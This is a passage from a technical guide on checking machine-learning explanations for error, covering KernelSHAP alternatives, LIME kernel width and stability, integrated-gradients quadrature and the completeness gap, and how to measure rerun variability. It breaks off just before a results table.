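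By this guide, many KernelSHAP users could get better estimates from the same number of model evaluations. With 20 features, the SHAP library's default budget is 104 evaluations per feature, well into the range where tree-based methods do better. With 100 features, it is only 22 per feature, and Leverage SHAP is the safer replacement. The shapiq library includes Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR and OddSHAP, so users can switch without having to code the estimator themselves.

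Permutation sampling remains reasonable when simplicity and an easy standard error matter more than efficiency.

A user can also check which approximation suits a particular model without more evaluations, by fitting a linear model and a tree ensemble to 90% of the coalitions already evaluated and comparing their predictions for the other 10%. If the tree ensemble predicts the held-out values much better, Tree MSR or OddSHAP should have much less noise than Leverage SHAP. If both predict them about equally well, Leverage SHAP will do nearly as well and is faster to compute.

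## Checking a LIME explanation for sampling noise and kernel width

LIME, like KernelSHAP, runs the model on altered copies of an input and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Its coefficients therefore contain sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of copies grows. They also depend on the kernel width, which sets how much weight goes to copies far from the original input. Changing the width changes the values the coefficients converge to, so extra samples cannot make up for a poor choice.

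### How LIME works

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default procedure for continuous tabular features:

1. Divide each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. Create 5,000 perturbed inputs. For each feature, pick a bin at random and then a random value within it.
3. Run the model on every perturbed input.
4. Give each perturbed input a weight of exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of features outside the applicant's own bins and ν is the kernel width.
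5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, with one yes-or-no variable per feature for whether it is in the applicant's bin. The coefficients are the attribution.

A coefficient of 0.12 for savings means the fitted risk is 0.12 higher when savings are in the applicant's bin than when they are outside it. All the randomness comes from step 2.

LIME is not very local at its default kernel width, which Garreau and von Luxburg give as √(0.75d). With 20 features, a typical perturbed input has 15 of them outside the applicant's bins and gets a weight of 0.61. An input with only 10 features outside gets 0.72, which is hardly more. Each coefficient is then close to the model's average output with the feature in the applicant's bin minus the average with it elsewhere, while all the other features vary over their full ranges.

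### How small noise changes the list of features

Users often limit the explanation to a few features, which LIME can select with a Lasso. The Lasso adds features one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with the current residual. If two features are nearly tied, a little sampling noise determines which one enters, and the other may not appear in the explanation.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a random forest trained on breast cancer data with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 perturbed inputs and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied between runs.

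The selection step can cause this instability by itself. Zhou and colleagues also applied the Lasso to an exactly linear function, x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, with independent features and no noise in the output. With 1,000 samples, the Lasso selected x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs, although ordinary least squares would have returned the exact coefficients every time.

### What more samples cannot change

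Take the function f(x) = x³ at x = 1, where the true slope is 3. Suppose LIME draws inputs from a normal distribution centred on 1 with standard deviation s, which plays the role of the kernel width. Write each input as 1 + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. Then

$$f=1+3sZ+3s^2Z^2+s^3Z^3$$

The fitted slope tends to the covariance of f with the input, divided by the input's variance. The Z² term has no covariance with Z, and the Z³ term has three times as much as Z itself, so

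$$\text{slope}\to\frac{3s^2+3s^4}{s^2}=3+3s^2$$

The table shows this limit, the approximate noise around it, and R², the share of the variation in f that the fitted line explains.

| s | Limit of the slope | Standard deviation, 100 samples | Standard deviation, 10,000 samples | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.03 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 1.15 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

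With s = 1, taking a hundred times as many samples makes the estimate ten times as precise, but it stays close to 6. That is a poor estimate of the slope at 1, but it correctly describes the best straight line over that wider neighbourhood.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients of the default tabular version also converge, as the number of perturbed inputs grows, to limits that depend on the kernel width. The theorem doesn't help in choosing a practical sample size, since it requires more than 10¹⁸ perturbed inputs for 20 features. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), found that even small changes in width alter the size of the coefficients, and advised against reading much into their exact values.

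The kernel width can also change a coefficient's sign. Suppose a model predicts risk from two features, savings and income. Having savings in the applicant's bin raises the risk by 0.10 if income is also in the applicant's bin, but lowers it by 0.10 otherwise. With a width of 0.4, most of the weight goes to inputs with income in the applicant's bin, and the coefficient for savings is +0.08. With a width of 1.06, it is −0.03. Both values are exact limits as the number of samples grows, so the difference is not due to sampling noise.

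Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, observed the effect of width on synthetic data with eight features and six regions. Only three features determined the label in each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point per region. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions rather than the three that determined the label locally. When they cut the standard deviation of the perturbations to a tenth in one of these regions, LIME found the three local features.

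Zhang and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty: sampling, the choice of settings, and variation between inputs in how credible the explanation looks. Drawing more samples reduces only the first. The variation between inputs comes partly from the model, because a text classifier may rely on sensible words in one document and arbitrary ones in another.

### Measuring stability across runs

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two scores, each from 0 to 100, for how consistent LIME's explanations are across repeated runs on the same input. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If every pair of runs shares six of seven features, the VSI is 86. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how often two runs' 95% confidence intervals for the same coefficient overlap.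 On a credit model with 20 features, doing ten runs and computing both indices took 10 to 12 seconds.

The VSI measures what its name suggests, but the CSI is easy to misread. A high CSI shows that the intervals match the variation between runs, not that the variation is small. The CSI counts a pair of runs as stable for a coefficient if their intervals overlap, and about 99% of pairs overlap when the intervals are calculated correctly, however wide they are. For example, a coefficient of 0.30 ± 0.20 in one run and −0.05 ± 0.20 in another counts as stable, although its sign has changed.

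The interval formula also understates uncertainty when the kernel is narrow. Suppose 500 of 5,000 perturbed inputs have a weight of 1 and the rest have almost none. The estimate is only as precise as one from 500 inputs, but the formula divides by 5,000, so the intervals are too narrow by a factor of about three. The standard deviation of each coefficient across runs is simpler and avoids both problems.

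### Choosing the width by how well the line fits

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) proposed *OptiLIME*, which chooses the width automatically. In their tests, a wider kernel lowered R² and raised the CSI. OptiLIME therefore takes a minimum R² from the user and searches for the largest width that achieves it. For x³, a minimum of 0.9 would give s = 0.25 and a slope of 3.18, reasonably close to 3.

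The method's main benefit is that it adapts to the input. Visani and colleagues explained a survival model's predictions for two people in a health survey, with a required R² of 0.9. The explanation for one person needed a narrower kernel, probably because the model was less linear near that person's data, and it had low stability scores. The searches took 123 and 147 seconds.

A wider kernel may not always be more stable. Part of the rise in the CSI probably comes from the interval formula, whose error shrinks as the weights become more equal. In the x³ table, the noise increases with the width, because the samples are drawn only from the neighbourhood and the function is less linear over a larger one. Standard LIME instead samples from the whole data range and gives distant samples little weight, so with a narrow kernel most of them barely affect the fit. With 20 features and a width of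 0.5, about ten of the 5,000 perturbed inputs have most of the weight.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, explained a random forest trained on wine data. At a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, and raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. In *OptiLIME*, Visani and colleagues identify the regression's default ridge penalty as one cause of coefficients shrinking towards zero. The penalty has little effect when the total weight of the samples is large, but it dominates when the kernel is narrow, so they recommend removing it.

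Gaudel and colleagues instead draw inputs at the desired distance and weight them equally. They call this Smoothed LIME, which is unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' method with the same abbreviation. For a neural network trained on diabetes data, it raised the average R² from 0.72 to 0.97. For a random forest on COMPAS, it made no difference: LIME and Smoothed LIME both scored 0.30. A forest's output is flat between its thresholds, so in a small enough neighbourhood the correct slopes are all zero and the explanation is useless.

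### S-LIME's test for enough samples

Once the width is fixed, the user has to decide how many perturbed inputs to draw. Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME (short for Stabilized-LIME) makes this decision during the Lasso selection. At each step it compares the two features that correlate most with the unexplained part of the output. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the average products of those features with the unexplained part, and let v be the variance of the difference between the products for a single input. S-LIME accepts the leading feature if

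$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>z_\alpha\sqrt{2v/n}$$

The test includes a factor of 2 because it checks whether a new run would agree, and a new run has noise of its own. If the gap is only z times the square root, with z less than the required z_α, S-LIME starts again with about n(z_α/z)² inputs. For example, with 1,000 inputs, z = 0.8 and z_α = 1.645, it would need about 4,200.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50 inputs from each of two datasets, with 20 runs per input. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the total number of distinct features across both lists. Two lists of five features that share four score 0.67. The sepsis model had 600 input features, from 25 measurements at each of 24 times.

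| Data | Features compared | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Breast cancer | Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis | Top 5 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The comparison gives S-LIME a large advantage, because LIME used 1,000 perturbed inputs while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis. It shows that more samples stabilise the feature selection, but not that S-LIME does better than LIME with the same larger number of samples. S-LIME is useful in practice because it chooses the number of samples for each prediction. It has an upper limit because no number of samples can separate two exactly tied features. It also compares only the top two candidates at each step, so it does not guarantee the whole ranking.

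### Credible intervals from one run

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which use Bayesian regression to give each coefficient a credible interval, a range that should contain the target with a stated probability. With the same perturbed inputs and kernel, the central estimates are identical to those of LIME or KernelSHAP, so the intervals measure the noise without reducing it.

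Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by calculating them from 100 perturbed inputs and counting how often they contained the coefficients from a run with 10,000. Across tabular data, handwritten digits and photographs, the 95% intervals contained those coefficients 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. BayesLIME's intervals can thus be trusted at the default settings, while BayesSHAP's are sometimes too narrow. BayesLIME's formula also counts inputs with almost no weight, so a very narrow kernel would cause the same error as in the CSI.

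The intervals also give a forecast of the remaining budget. After S perturbed inputs, the number still needed for a 95% interval of ±W is

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

where s² is the average weighted squared error of the linear fit and π̄ is the average weight. With S = 200, s² = 0.02, π̄ = 0.6 and W = 0.02, the forecast is about 1,080 more. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the centre to one end. The formula also assumes that each feature is present half the time, as in images. In tabular LIME a feature is in the applicant's bin only a quarter of the time, which raises the total by about a third when the weights are nearly equal.

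For images of the digit 4, the forecasts ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and up to 20,000 at stricter ones.

As the sample grows, the intervals around the coefficients shrink toward zero, but the error of the linear fit does not. BayesLIME reports this error separately. Neither BayesLIME nor S-LIME can determine whether the kernel width suits the user's question.

Slack and colleagues also report that their methods are 53% more stable on average. Stability here means how little explanations change when the input changes slightly, not how little they change between reruns. The figure depends on focused sampling, an optional feature that runs the model on the perturbed inputs for which the regression's predictions are most uncertain.

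### Newer methods and a 2026 comparison

*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) introduced EAGLE, which refines focused sampling by choosing perturbed inputs that are both close to the original and informative about the most uncertain coefficients. The paper compared EAGLE with eight other methods on 50 inputs per dataset, with 500 model runs per explanation. The table gives the average Jaccard index for the top five features.

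| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Census income | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| BayesLIME, focused sampling | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| GLIME, draws inputs from the kernel | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Tilia, fits a small decision tree | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| DLIME, uses clusters of real data | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.16 | – |
| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

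BayesLIME was no more repeatable than plain LIME on these tabular datasets, but EAGLE was. DLIME has the lowest scores in the table, even though it is designed to avoid random sampling, so its reruns should agree perfectly. Something other than the perturbations may have varied between its runs.

EAGLE is also much slower than LIME, taking 8.2 seconds per explanation on COMPAS against LIME's 0.11. In 8.2 seconds, LIME could use more than 40,000 perturbed inputs, which would cut its noise about ninefold. EAGLE is therefore worth considering only when each model run takes a long time.

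Choosing inputs selectively can also change the value being estimated. For x³ with s = 1, a method that sampled only 0 and 2 would find a slope of 4 instead of 6. Slack and colleagues checked focused sampling against a run with 10,000 random inputs and found only a small difference. Chugh and colleagues' stability scores do not measure this kind of shift.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) gives another reason not to choose a method by stability alone. It compared image LIME with two variants that fill hidden regions with realistic content, using ten runs on each of 100 images. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, LIME scored 0.889 and the variants scored 0.852 and 0.723. A user worried about unrealistic inputs might still prefer the variant that scored 0.852, since it is only slightly less stable than LIME.

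### Why a good R² is not enough

R² measures how closely the linear model matches the outputs in one run. *ABLE* (2025) correctly lists this kind of fit and stability as separate requirements. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, does not keep them separate. It takes a high R² as evidence that the coefficients represent the model well, and stable coefficients as evidence that the linear approximation works.

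A high R² does not show that an explanation is stable across runs, and a low R² does not show that it is unstable. A regression with 20 coefficients and an intercept can fit 21 perturbed inputs perfectly, so R² is 1 even if the next run gives completely different coefficients. Feature selection causes the same problem in large samples. For the function 3x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, with independent features of equal variance, keeping x₁ and x₂ gives an R² of 0.95, and keeping x₁ and x₃ gives 0.94, so explanations with different features can fit almost equally well. Conversely, the slope for x³ with s = 1 is very stable with 10,000 samples, although R² is only 0.60.

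### Width first, then sample count

Users should check how their software defines kernel width before comparing widths. With 20 features, the published defaults are 3.87, 3.35 (0.75√d, where d is the number of features, in Chugh and colleagues) and 0.75 (in Gaudel and colleagues). The kernel formulas also differ. At a distance of 3, a width of 2 gives a weight of 0.32 with the formula in Garreau and von Luxburg, 0.11 with the one in Slack and colleagues, and 0.01 with the one in OptiLIME.

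The scale of the perturbations matters as much as the kernel width. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 perturbed inputs and a kernel width of 0.1. If the perturbations had a standard deviation of 1 in each of ten features, nearly all the perturbed inputs would have a weight close to zero.

A reasonable procedure is then:

1. **Decide what counts as nearby.** A rejected applicant may care about changes of up to $2,000 in savings, while an auditor may want to compare the applicant with the whole population. Choose a width and perturbation scale to match.
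2. **Try half and double that width.** Use a large sample, such as 20,000 perturbed inputs, with no ridge penalty or feature selection. Calculate R² on new perturbed inputs that the regression has not seen.
3. **Fix the width.** Keep the intended one if its R² is acceptable. Otherwise try a narrower one, and use a different method if none works. Report any important feature whose sign or rank changes between widths.
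4. **Measure the noise.** Run LIME ten times with 1,000 perturbed inputs and different seeds, and calculate each coefficient's standard deviation. If the largest is 0.012 and the user wants 0.003, the final run needs 1,000 × (0.012/0.003)², or 16,000 inputs.
5. **Select features last.** Run LIME with the larger sample and rank the full set of coefficients. If the last feature on the list and the first one left out differ by less than the noise, include both or draw more samples.

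## Checking integrated gradients and other gradient methods for numerical error

Integrated gradients uses no random sampling, so a rerun returns the same attributions even when they are inaccurate. Their error comes from replacing an integral with a finite sum. Users can check for it by testing both whether the attributions add up to the right total and whether each one changes when the sum has more terms, since each test catches errors that the other misses.

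### How integrated gradients works

The gradient of a model's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature moves slightly. It can be zero even for a feature that matters. In an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient is zero when the feature equals 2, although the feature produced the whole rise.

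Integrated gradients avoids this problem by collecting gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. For a model F, the attribution of feature i is

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The baseline is part of the definition of the attribution, so changing it changes the correct value.

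The exact attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. It holds for ordinary neural networks, including those with ReLU units, whose gradients are discontinuous at some points.

### Replacing the integral with a sum

Software usually has no formula for the integral, so it calculates the gradient at m points along the path and averages the results. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* divides the path into m equal steps and uses the right endpoint of each:

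$$\hat\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

The difference between this sum and the integral is the quadrature error. It is entirely bias, because the points are the same in every run.

For example, take F = x₁²x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Along the path both features equal α, so the two gradients are 2α² and α². Their integrals, 2/3 and 1/3, are the exact attributions. The midpoint rule, which uses the middle of each step instead of its end, comes much closer to them:

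| Rule | Steps | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | 0.6667 | 0.3333 | 1 |
| Right endpoint | 10 | 0.7700 | 0.3850 | 1.1550 |
| Right endpoint | 20 | 0.7175 | 0.3588 | 1.0763 |
| Midpoint | 10 | 0.6650 | 0.3325 | 0.9975 |
| Midpoint | 20 | 0.6663 | 0.3331 | 0.9994 |

Because the gradients grow along the path, the right-endpoint rule uses the largest value in each step and overestimates the integral. With the midpoint rule, the errors in the two halves of each step mostly cancel. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the right-endpoint rule's error and quarters the midpoint rule's. The right-endpoint rule would need about 600 steps to match the accuracy of the midpoint rule with ten.

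*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found the same halving in practice when it varied the number of steps for a related method on data with 100 synthetic features. The midpoint rule needs no more computation, because both rules use one gradient per step. However, *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that the midpoint rule converges faster only if the model is smooth enough along the path.

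The sum can be exact for models whose gradients are polynomials along the path. Gauss–Legendre quadrature chooses both the points and their weights so that n points integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1 exactly. Two points are enough for the example above. In *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a graph neural network whose output is a polynomial in its inputs. With four blocks, its gradients have degree at most 15 along the path, so eight points left only rounding error. The network's accuracy was within one percentage point of a standard network's on all five datasets. The guarantee of exactness does not cover networks with ReLU units or attention, or attributions for softmax probabilities.

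### The completeness gap

The completeness gap is the sum of the computed attributions minus the difference F(x) − F(x′). Papers also call it the completeness error, the residual or the convergence delta. Calculating it takes only two more model runs, one at the input x and one at the baseline x′.

The gap measures the quadrature error of the total. To see why, let g(α) be the rate at which the output changes along the path. By the chain rule,

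$$g(\alpha)=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

Suppose the software uses points α_k with weights w_k, the same for every feature. Adding up the computed attributions gives the weighted sum of g at those points, and the integral of g is the total change in the output. Therefore

$$\sum_i\hat\phi_i-\bigl[F(x)-F(x')\bigr]=\sum_k w_k\,g(\alpha_k)-\int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

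The right-hand side is the error from replacing the integral of g with a sum. Feng and colleagues prove this for the right-endpoint rule, but the argument works for any rule that treats all features alike. In the example, the gap is 0.155 with ten right-endpoint steps and −0.0025 with ten midpoint steps.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends adding steps until the attributions sum to within 5% of the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline. When those outputs are nearly equal, a percentage is misleading because even a tiny error is large relative to their difference, so an absolute limit works better.

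### A gap of zero with the wrong attributions

For F = x₁² + 2x₂ − x₂², with the same baseline and input, the gradients along the path are 2α and 2 − 2α, so the exact attributions are both 1. Ten right-endpoint steps give 1.1 and 0.9. These sum to 2, exactly the rise in the output, so the gap is zero even though both attributions are off by 10% and the tied features appear to have a clear order.

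The gap would be zero with any number of steps, because one gradient rises along the path as fast as the other falls and the errors cancel. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, point out that the gap is only a lower bound on the true error, which is the sum of the features' absolute errors. Here the bound is 0 and the true error is 0.2.

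The remedy is to double the number of steps and compare each attribution separately. With 20 steps, the values become 1.05 and 0.95. Each has changed by 0.05 and is still 0.05 from its exact value. For smooth models, the change after doubling is about equal to the remaining error with the right-endpoint rule, and about three times the remaining error with the midpoint rule. With the right-endpoint rule, the earlier gradients can be reused, so going from 10 to 20 steps requires only ten new ones.

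For some related methods, the gap does not test numerical accuracy. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) calculates how much the output changes in each step and divides that change among the features in proportion to their squared gradients, so the total is correct with any number of steps. Its attributions also converge to different values from those of integrated gradients. For x₁²x₂, they tend to 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 2/3 and 1/3. Methods that give some parts of the path more weight than others have the opposite problem. According to *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), they are generally not complete, so they can have a gap even when the integral is exact.

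A small gap also does not show whether the software used the intended baseline. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributed a language model's uncertainty about an answer to the words in a prompt. In one case, adding a test result to the prompt lowered the uncertainty score by 0.479. Using the prompt without the result as a baseline required aligning it with the longer prompt, which changed its score so much that the difference became an increase of 0.003. The attributions matched that increase with a gap of about 0.00001 but did not explain the original drop. Comparing the model's output on the baseline before and after such preparation would reveal the problem.

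### How many steps recent studies needed

The original 2017 advice for integrated gradients was to use 20 to 300 steps, or 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. Recent studies that tested convergence found a similarly wide range.

At the low end, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) used 64 steps for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its method divides integrated gradients further, among the routes that a signal can take through the network. The attributions summed to within 1% of the output difference even at the smallest number of steps tried. The list of strongest routes needed more steps to settle, so a user who checked only the sum would have stopped too early. For the vast majority of images, the list at 64 steps shared over 90% of its entries with the list at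 512 steps.

The same study needed 512 steps for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For pictures of pill bottles, the gap was 1.8% at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. These figures are for averages over 50 images, so errors for single images may be larger.

Language models have needed more integration steps. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The gap changed little beyond 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen converged more slowly, so they used 1,000 steps for it. They suggest that differences in architecture may explain this, but did not test it.

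The number of steps needed can also vary between baselines for the same input. For one question, Achara and colleagues averaged integrated gradients over 128 baseline prompts. They used 512 steps for 123 of the prompts and 2,048 for the other five, which took 73,216 gradient calculations rather than the 262,144 needed to use 2,048 for all of them. They checked the gap for each prompt before averaging because errors with opposite signs could cancel in the average.

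Adding more steps does not fix rounding errors. In the same study, one calculation for a Llama model failed to produce finite numbers in one 16-bit format but worked in another.

### Why some models need more steps

A model needs more steps when its gradients change quickly along the path. Suppose a predicted probability depends on one feature, x, which goes from 0 to 1:

$$F=\frac{1}{1+e^{-100(x-0.3)}}$$

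The probability climbs from 10% to 90% between x = 0.278 and x = 0.322 and is nearly flat elsewhere. The exact attribution is almost 1. With ten steps, the right-endpoint rule samples the gradient at the steepest point and returns 2.50, while the midpoint rule samples on either side of that point and returns 0.13. The steps have to be narrow enough to capture the climb, and the midpoint rule gives 0.71 with 20 steps and 0.99 with 40.

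If the climb were ten times as steep, the midpoint rule would return almost zero with both 10 and 20 steps. Doubling the steps would then show no change, but the gap would be close to −1, so a user who doubles the steps should still check the gap.

The numerical error also depends on which output is explained. The log-odds in this example are 100(x − 0.3), whose gradient is constant, so a single step gives the exact attribution. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* recommends explaining a classifier's scores before they become probabilities, partly to avoid the flat regions. That makes the calculation easier but changes the quantity being explained, so it suits only users who want an explanation on that scale.

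### RiemannOpt's choice of sample points

Equal steps waste effort where the gradient barely changes. RiemannOpt, which Swain and Singhi introduced, puts more points where it changes quickly. It starts from an approximate bound on the error of a left-endpoint sum R for an integral I:

$$|R-I|\lesssim\frac12\sum_i|h'(\alpha_i)|\,(\alpha_{i+1}-\alpha_i)^2$$

where h is the quantity being integrated for one feature and h′ is its rate of change along the path. With many points, the bound is smallest when their density is proportional to the square root of |h′|. A region where the gradient changes four times as fast therefore gets points twice as close together.

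Swain and Singhi estimated the average |h′| from 200 images, found the points that minimised the bound, and reused them for about 40,000 ImageNet images. For paths that start from a black image, the gradients changed fastest about a tenth of the way along, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. The table gives the gap relative to the output difference. Blur IG is a variant whose path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one.

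| Method | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, equal steps | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients, RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Blur IG, equal steps | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| Blur IG, RiemannOpt | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |

For Blur IG, RiemannOpt does as well with 16 points as equal steps do with 64. For ordinary integrated gradients, it needs more than half as many points as equal steps, and its advantage disappears by 128 points, where the gap is still above 5%. RiemannOpt is therefore most useful for explaining many images with few points per image.

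### SmoothGrad and expected gradients

SmoothGrad and expected gradients do use random sampling, so their results have sampling noise. SmoothGrad's target depends on how much noise the user adds to the copies of the input. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines. For each draw, it picks a random baseline B and a random point α on the path, and calculates

$$c_i=(x_i-B_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(B+\alpha(x-B)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

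The attribution is the average of n such draws. As with permutation sampling, its standard error is the standard deviation of the draws divided by √n. The same formula works for SmoothGrad, with each noisy copy's gradient as one draw. The draws must be independent, so if the software uses several points for each baseline, the user should average those first and count each baseline as one draw.

Sampling random points is an inefficient way to calculate an integral along a single path. For x₁²x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), the draws for x₁ are 2α², with a standard deviation of 0.60, so one hundred draws give a standard error of 0.06. The midpoint rule's error with ten steps is 0.0017, and random sampling would need about 128,000 draws to get a standard error that small. Random sampling makes more sense when the baselines vary, because a fixed number of draws can then cover many of them.

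For expected gradients, the attributions should sum to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines, and the gap is the difference between the two. The gap includes sampling noise, so it may not be close to zero for a single draw. Achara and colleagues compared runs with different numbers of draws on four synthetic cases. With training prompts as baselines, the median rank correlation between the runs was 0.995, so the order of the words hardly changed. But the attribution values differed by a median of 16%, and the median gap was 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the researchers' limit.

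## Rerunning an explanation and measuring how much it changes

Rerunning a sampled explanation on the same model and input is the most direct way to see its noise. The results are easy to misread, because a fixed seed can hide the noise and some measures of change miss the differences readers care about. In one study, the numerical distance between two runs was almost never large, yet on one dataset the top three features differed in nearly half of all comparisons.

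### What to hold fixed and what to vary

A lender could run the test as follows:

1. Save the trained model and the input, and confirm that the prediction is identical in every run.
2. Run the explainer at least ten times at the intended budget, changing only its random seed. If the background rows stand in for a larger dataset, draw new rows each time.
3. Check that changing the seed changes the draws. KernelSHAP's coalition seed, for example, had no effect in some of Hwang and colleagues' runs.
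4. Retrain the model on the same data with several training seeds, and explain the same input several times with each new model.

Step 2 measures only sampling noise, while step 4 also measures real differences between models. Suppose an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.012 across reruns of one model, and 0.020 across retrained models, each explained once. Independent variances add, so retraining contributes a standard deviation of √(0.020² − 0.012²), or 0.016. Using more samples per explanation would reduce the 0.012 but not the 0.016.

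This test keeps the input fixed. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how attributions respond to small changes in the input. That is a separate question, because changing the input may also change the correct attribution.

Fixing the random seed makes a result reproducible, which is useful for an audit, but it also repeats the same error on every run. In the three-feature loan example, an estimator that draws one random ordering would draw the same one each time if the seed were fixed, so it would be as biased as an estimator that always uses that ordering.

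Software can fix a seed without the user noticing. According to SHAP's documentation, `shap.utils.sample`, the library's helper for sampling background data, draws 100 rows with a seed of 0 by default. With eight features, KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition, so reruns with those rows would give almost identical results. A different 100 rows could still change which feature ranks first. The same seed may also draw different rows after an upgrade, because version 0.42 switched the helper from sampling with replacement to sampling without replacement.

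### Three measures of change

Hwang and colleagues compare pairs of runs with three measures. The Euclidean distance combines the changes in all the attributions:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$$

The top-k Jaccard distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index of the two top-k sets. For k = 3 it can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. It ignores the order within each set.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account and gives more weight to the top of the list. Let A_ℓ be the share of the first ℓ features that two rankings have in common. For d features, with p = 1 − 1/d,

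$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d$$

Identical rankings score 1, so the corresponding distance is 1 − RBO.

For example, suppose two runs explain the same applicant:

| | Income | Debt | Savings | Loan size | Payment history | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| Run 2 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.010 |

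No attribution moves by more than 0.006, and the Euclidean distance is only 0.010. But the top three features change from income, debt and savings to payment history, loan size and savings. The two sets have one feature in common out of five in total, so the Jaccard distance is 0.8. For RBO, the shares A₁ to A₆ are 0, 0, 1/3, 3/4, 1 and 1, which give an overlap of 0.59 and a distance of 0.41. An applicant who received only the ranked list would get quite different advice from the two runs.

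### How often the top features change

Hwang and colleagues tested this on four datasets and five types of model, from decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. For each prediction, they ran the explainer five times with 100 background rows, which gives ten pairs of runs. On the largest test sets, with about 9,000 people each, one configuration took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

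To decide what counts as a large change, they simulated random explanations. For Euclidean distance, they split a total attribution of 0.4 at random among the features, with the top third receiving 60% to 80% on average. For rankings, they shuffled one shared order so that each additional swapped pair multiplied the probability of the resulting order by 0.3 to 0.5. In both cases, they set the threshold at the lowest average distance across the settings they tried.

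By Euclidean distance, the share of comparisons above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The top features changed much more often. These are the results for the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn rows:

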